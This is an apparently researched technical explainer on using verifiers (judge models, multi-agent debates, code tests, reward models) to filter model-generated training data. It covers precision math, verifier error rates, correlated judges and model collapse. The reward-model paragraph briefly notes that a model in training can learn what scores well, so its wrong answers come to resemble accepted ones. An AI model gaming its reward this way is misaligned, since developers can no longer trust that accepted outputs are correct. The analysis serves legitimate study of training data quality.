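Suppose a share $c$ of the candidate answers is correct, and the verifier accepts a correct answer with probability $t$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. A share $ct$ of all candidates is then correct and accepted, and a share $(1-c)f$ is wrong and accepted. The correct share of the accepted answers, called the precision, is

$$\frac{ct}{ct + (1-c)f}.$$

If a verifier accepts a fraction $t$ of correct answers and a fraction $f$ of wrong ones, filtering multiplies the ratio of correct to wrong answers by $t/f$. A verifier that accepts 80 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones quadruples the ratio. If $t$ and $f$ are equal, filtering only shrinks the dataset, and if $f$ is larger, it raises the share of wrong answers.

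Cheng, Liu and colleagues measured these rates in *VeRA* (2026) on 195 candidate answers to 58 hard competition problems. Each problem had one correct candidate and two or three wrong ones, for a total of 58 correct and 137 wrong. A single judge model and a debate among five agents each assessed every candidate, both using GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting.

In this case the check was itself a debate, in which agents received a finished answer and had to decide whether it was right. One agent solved the problem from scratch, while others checked the algebra, the theorems, the boundary cases and the numbers. In each of up to five rounds, every agent had to answer an opposing claim and carry out a new check. The system accepted an answer only if at least three agents found positive evidence for it. Such a debate counts as a verifier if it is separate from the discussion that produced the answers.

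| Average of three runs | Single judge | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, of 58 | 30.3 | 37.0 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 137 | 24.7 | 3.0 |
| $t$ | 52.3% | 63.8% |
| $f$ | 18.0% | 2.2% |
| Precision | 55.1% | 92.5% |

For the debate, the formula gives 0.297 × 0.638 / (0.297 × 0.638 + 0.703 × 0.022), or 92.5 per cent. The ratio $t/f$ was about 3 for the single judge and 29 for the debate.

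Even if $t$ and $f$ stayed the same, precision would be different on data with a different share of correct candidates. If 70 per cent of the candidates had been correct, precision would have been 87 per cent for the single judge and 99 per cent for the debate. With only 5 per cent correct, it would have been 13 and 61 per cent.

The debate used up to 25 model calls per candidate, compared with one for the judge. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the gain reflects these extra calls as well as the exchange of arguments. They did not test a vote among 25 independent judges, which would have separated the two effects. $f$ is also likely to be higher when the debating and checking agents are copies of one model, because the checkers may accept the debaters' mistakes.

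### Where each verifier goes wrong

Comparing a final answer with a known solution is the most reliable way to check it, but right answers that come from bad reasoning will also pass. Suppose a model can solve 40 per cent of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It will get another 15 per cent right by luck, so 27 per cent of the answers that pass the check have reasoning that doesn't support them. Training will reinforce that reasoning too. Guesses are less likely to be right on problems with numerical answers.

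The recorded solution can also be wrong. Cheng and colleagues had a language model rewrite maths problems and write programs to compute the new answers. Experts initially accepted only 75.4 per cent of 2,299 problems that were meant to be harder and had passed the automatic checks. Some programs mishandled boundary cases, and some questions had two possible readings. Repairs raised the usable share to 95.1 per cent.

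Code tests miss any bug that their inputs don't trigger. Shu used a fixed 20 per cent of each problem's tests as a quick check on the seven judges' verdicts. When the check could overrule the panel after discussion, it reversed three verdicts, and only one of those reversals was correct. The two wrong reversals must have involved faulty code that passed the partial tests, since correct code can't fail them. The check also left nearly all of the panel's 22 errors uncorrected. Tests and panels of language models make different kinds of mistakes, but both can miss a subtle bug.

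A reward model can score any answer, including an essay, but it may reward length or a confident style. If it does, it tends to reject short correct answers and accept long wrong ones. A fixed threshold is unreliable when scores aren't comparable across prompts. Ranking two answers to the same prompt avoids that problem, but it always produces a winner, even when both answers are wrong. Over repeated training, the model can learn what scores well, so its wrong answers look more like accepted ones and $f$ rises. If the same reward model grades the final result, as in the Stanford project, the evaluation won't reveal this.

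Judge models can fail because they lack the knowledge to assess an answer. In *Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026), one model answered a question and defended its answer with three to five separate claims. A second model challenged the weakest claim, repeatedly if necessary, and then accepted or rejected the answer. In the table, an answer counts as accepted only if the first model never changed it. GPQA Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam covers expert questions from many fields.

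| Answering model and verifier | Questions | Right overall | Accepted | Right among accepted | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 76.8% | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 77.8% | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 94.4% | 57% | 97.3% | 90.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 20.1% | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
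| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 45.6% | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

The third row shows why precision alone is a poor measure of a verifier. The answers Flash-Lite accepted were right 97.3 per cent of the time, but mainly because Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly always right. Most of the answers Flash-Lite rejected were also correct.

Using Haiku to filter Sonnet's answers would have made the data more accurate on GPQA Diamond but less accurate on Humanity's Last Exam. On GPQA Diamond, Haiku accepted about 84 per cent of the right answers and 52 per cent of the wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted about 23 per cent of the right answers and 33 per cent of the wrong ones. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that Haiku challenged the answers it partly understood and accepted those it couldn't evaluate. A developer therefore needs to measure the verifier's acceptance rates for right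 and wrong answers, $t$ and $f$, on questions like the ones in the training data.

A model that checks its own answer has the same knowledge gaps it had when writing it. When Sonnet wrote and checked answers in a single response, and had to raise at least one challenge, the answers it accepted were right 13.6 percentage points more often than the rest. With Haiku as a separate verifier under the same requirement, the difference was 29.1 points, even though Haiku is the weaker model. The second setup also put the two roles in separate conversations, so the larger difference may not come only from using a different model.

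### Several verifiers with a vote

A developer can also filter debate outputs with several verifiers. *Fault-Tolerant Preference Alignment via Multi-Agent Verification* uses verifiers for factuality, safety, ethics and trustworthiness, and adds a preference pair to the training data only if at least $k$ of the $n$ verifiers approve it. The paper gives a theoretical guarantee that, under mild assumptions, this rule can reduce the amount of corrupted data exponentially, though it also discards some good data.

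An invented example shows where the guarantee comes from and what it depends on. Four verifiers each accept 80 per cent of good pairs and 20 per cent of bad ones, and 70 per cent of the pairs are good. The results below assume that the verifiers' mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Good pairs kept | Bad pairs kept | Good share of kept pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 80.0% | 20.0% | 90.3% |
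| At least 2 of 4 | 97.3% | 18.1% | 92.6% |
| At least 3 of 4 | 81.9% | 2.7% | 98.6% |
| All 4 | 41.0% | 0.2% | 99.8% |

Now suppose that half of each verifier's wrong acceptances are shared by all four. Every rule then keeps at least 10 per cent of the bad pairs. If all four votes are required, only 90.5 per cent of the kept pairs are good, about the same as with a single verifier, and 59 per cent of the good pairs are discarded. Shared mistakes are common in practice. Shu cites a study by Kohli finding that correlated errors leave a panel of language-model judges with far fewer effective votes than members.

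Verifiers that look for different faults are less likely to share a blind spot. But if only one of them checks facts, a rule that accepts any answer approved by three of the four verifiers can let through a false answer that is safe and ethical. A developer could avoid this by giving the fact-checker a veto.

The paper reports that Qwen2-7B, after DPO training on the approved pairs, refused harmless requests less often and was more robust to noisy data. The tests covered safety, summarisation, and factual and biomedical questions. Stricter rules had mixed effects on factual coverage and calibration, depending on the dataset.

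### First answers or final ones

Discussion can make a check useless if the check is only one vote among many. Shu replaced one judge's vote with the result of the partial code tests, doing this for each of the seven judges in turn on 291 pieces of code. Before discussion, this corrected the majority in 8 of 2,037 trials and never made it wrong, though the eight corrections involved only two pieces of code. After one round of discussion, the check changed nothing, because a single vote can change the majority only when the judges are split four to three, and hardly any such splits were left.

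A filter that can reject an answer outright doesn't depend on the vote. But it should check the answers from every round, because some right answers disappear during discussion. This requires more checks than filtering only the final answers.

Checking only the questions on which the first votes were close can save money but leave most of the panel's errors in the data. In Shu's full set of 600 pieces of code, the 98 with a four-to-three vote account for about a third of the errors.

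Unanimous first answers therefore need a check too. Sedoc and colleagues had Sonnet answer each GPQA Diamond question eight times independently. All eight answers agreed on 142 questions and were right on 130 of them. In a separate run that required at least one challenge, Haiku accepted Sonnet's answer on 107 of the 142 questions, made up of 103 of the 130 right cases and only 4 of the 12 wrong ones. Keeping only the unanimous answers that Haiku also accepted raised accuracy from 91.5 to 96.3 per cent.

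After debating, three copies of Sonnet agreed on 95 per cent of the questions and were right on 85.7 per cent of those. The independent answers agreed less often, but their agreement was a better sign that they were right.

### One side of the pair or both

For a maths problem with a single right answer, checking only the chosen answer is enough if the verifier is perfect, because any different rejected answer must be wrong. With an imperfect verifier, checking both answers removes more reversed pairs.

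In one possible breakdown of MACA's split votes, 100 pairs made by majority vote include 54 that are correct, 28 that are reversed and 18 that contain two wrong answers. We assume that the verifier accepts 80 per cent of right answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones, and that its errors on the two answers in a pair are independent.

| Rule | Correct pairs | Reversed pairs | Both wrong | Reversed share |
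|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 54 | 28 | 18 | 28% |
| Accept the chosen answer | 43.2 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 11% |
| Accept the chosen answer and reject the other | 34.6 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 3% |
| The same, but swap the labels if the verifier says the opposite | 52.5 | 3.3 | 5.8 | 5% |

The last rule leaves nearly as many correct pairs as there were at the start. Most of the additional correct pairs come from debates in which the majority outvoted a lone agent that was right, and a filter that only discards pairs loses those answers.

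Some checks show that an answer is wrong more reliably than they show that it is right. Code that fails a sound test is wrong, but code that passes a few tests may still contain a bug. Partial tests are therefore good evidence that the rejected answer is wrong, but weaker evidence that the chosen answer is right.

On open-ended prompts, both answers may be good or both bad, so checking one side is little help in judging the other. Accept-or-reject checks also don't remove differences in style between the two sides.

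### What filtering removes

Even a careful verifier rejects many correct answers, especially hard ones. The checking debate in *VeRA* rejected an average of 21 of the 58 correct candidates. Cheng and colleagues found that some of these solutions were too difficult to check, agents raised mistaken objections to others, and the evidence for the rest was too mixed to reach the threshold.

A stricter threshold rejects more good problems. Cheng and colleagues checked their rewritten problems with a judge that saw the computed answer twice and slightly altered answers three times. They compared two thresholds on 50 problems that people had assessed. Requiring four of the five judgements to be right let through one bad problem and rejected three good ones. Requiring all five let through no bad problems but rejected fourteen good ones. They also suggest that the check favours easier problems. When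 they rewrote a set of olympiad problems to make them harder, the average score of 16 models rose from 31.8 to 44.6 per cent, and they give the check as one of three likely reasons.

A filter can also change the mix of topics. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5.4-mini, the verifier, accepted 16 per cent of GPT-5.4's chemistry answers and 70 per cent of its physics answers. Chemistry made up 47 per cent of the questions but would make up only about 18 per cent of the filtered data. Lower accuracy in chemistry explains only part of the gap in acceptance rates. Figures from Sedoc and colleagues imply that the verifier kept roughly a quarter of the correct chemistry answers and nearly three-quarters of the correct physics answers. A model trained on the filtered data would get little practice in its weaker subject. Setting a quota for each topic would prevent this, but would require more candidate answers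 in topics that are difficult for the verifier.

A verified preference pair needs one right and one wrong answer, so very easy and very hard prompts often yield no pair, even with a perfect verifier. If three independent agents are each right with probability $p$, the chance of getting both kinds of answer is $1 - p^3 - (1-p)^3$. This is 75 per cent for $p = 0.5$ but only 27 per cent for $p = 0.1$ or $p = 0.9$.

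Filtering can also reduce variety within a topic. A judge that accepts only solutions set out in a familiar way will discard unusual but correct methods, and training on the rest makes the model less likely to use them. The acceptance rate for each prompt doesn't show this, so a developer would have to compare the solutions before and after filtering.

At the maximum of 25 calls per candidate, the checking debate would need 4,875 calls to accept 40 answers, or about 122 calls per accepted answer. The single judge needed between three and four calls per accepted answer, but almost half of the answers it accepted were wrong.

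### Experiments that combine debate with a check

Several teams have gotten good results from training models on debate data that they first checked against known answers. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the checking.

In *Parameters vs. Context*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions using retrieved documents, some of which were misleading. In their method, TRACE, the model to be trained proposes answers, a stronger model criticises them, and a third model decides when to stop. The researchers compare each proposed answer with the known answer. Training then raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of up to two wrong ones from each debate, using separate losses for correct and wrong answers instead of DPO.

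The table gives Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy when parts of the method were removed one at a time. The average covers six sets of questions, half with correct documents and half with misleading ones.

| Version | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 65.51% |
| All debate roles played by the model itself | 64.09% |
| No debate | 62.75% |
| No loss terms against unfinished answers | 61.37% |

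Debate added 2.8 points, about half of which depended on having stronger models as critic and judge. The terms that discourage unfinished answers added more than debate did. Every version used the known answers, so the experiment measures what debate adds to checked data but not how much the check improves debate data.

In *Debating Truth*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge factual claims. Two agents argue for and against a claim, and a moderator gives a verdict with reasons. The researchers ran these debates on 3,068 claims that human fact-checkers had already assessed. The moderator's verdict matched the human one on 2,148 claims, which the researchers used for SFT. For the other 920, another model, the Corrector, received the human verdict and wrote reasons for it. The Corrector's response became the chosen answer in a DPO pair, and the moderator's mistaken response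 became the rejected one.

Without the human verdicts, 30 per cent of the moderator's responses would have entered the data with a wrong conclusion. The table shows the accuracy of a Llama 3.1 8B moderator on 500 other claims.

| Training | Fact-checkers' evidence | Retrieved evidence | No evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 53.4% | 46.0% |
| SFT | 81.2% | 67.2% | 46.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | 83.4% | 72.0% | 65.0% |

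The DPO stage had its largest effect when the model had no evidence to assess, so the model must have learned something besides weighing evidence, perhaps which verdicts are common. The untrained moderator often gave a neutral verdict when the evidence was clear, and the preference pairs may have taught it to stop doing so. The rate at which it wrongly found retrieved evidence conflicting fell from 26.2 to 1.5 per cent after both training stages.

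The Corrector also has the weakness of any check on final answers. It must explain how the human verdict follows from the debate, even if neither side made a good case for that verdict. The verdict is then right, but the Corrector may have made up the reasons to fit it.

The comparison by He and colleagues removes the whole DPO stage, including all training on the 920 difficult claims. It has no version trained on the moderator's unchecked verdicts, so the results don't show how much of the benefit comes from checking and how much from more training.

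None of these experiments isolates the effect of checking debate pairs. The Stanford project's recovery from 46 to 53 per cent doesn't either, because the loss and the amount of training changed along with the check. The closest test is Samanta and colleagues' comparison of debate labels with correct ones, which found little difference on average but ran under a token limit that may have favoured the debate labels. *Fault-Tolerant Preference Alignment* concerns filtered preference pairs, but its multiple agents check the data rather than debate the answers.

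A direct test of the check would train three copies of the same model on data from one set of debate pairs, with the same loss and number of steps. The first copy would train on all the pairs, the second on only the pairs that a verifier accepts, and the third on a random sample the same size as the accepted set. Comparing the second and third would separate the value of the check from the effect of having less data.

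### Evidence from verified synthetic data

Research on synthetic data, which is written by models instead of people, addresses a similar question without debate. Training on such data can make models much worse, a problem known as model collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that selecting the data with a verifier can prevent this, and it studies when selection works.

The filtering formula gives a simple condition of this kind. With two possible answers to each question, training moves the model in the right direction on average only if more than half of the accepted answers are correct, which requires

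$$\frac{t}{f} > \frac{1-c}{c}.$$

If 40 per cent of the candidates are correct, $t/f$ must exceed 1.5, and even the single judge in Cheng and colleagues' study would be good enough. If only 20 per cent are correct, $t/f$ must exceed 4, and that judge would not be good enough. A verifier that is far from perfect can still turn harmful data into useful data, but it has to be better when the questions are harder.

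The benefit of checking may not last over many rounds. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) analyses a cycle in which a model generates data, a verifier filters it and the model trains on what remains. At first, the filter helps by reducing random variation. In the long run, the model converges to the verifier's knowledge, and a biased verifier moves it away from the truth.

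Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier is biased towards 11, and each round halves the model's distance from 11. A model that starts at 14 moves to 12.5, 11.75 and 11.375. Its error falls from 4 to below 1.4 in three rounds but never drops below 1. A model that starts at 10.2 moves to 10.6, 10.8 and 10.9, so its error grows from 0.2 to 0.9.

The theory assumes a simple statistical model with a single truth to recover, which the paper notes may not exist in natural language. The paper's experiments with language models agree with the theory only qualitatively. Still, the second case is a realistic worry for debate, because a group of agents may be more accurate than the judge a developer can afford to run on every answer. Testing the model after each round on solved problems that the verifier has never scored would show when further filtering starts to do harm.
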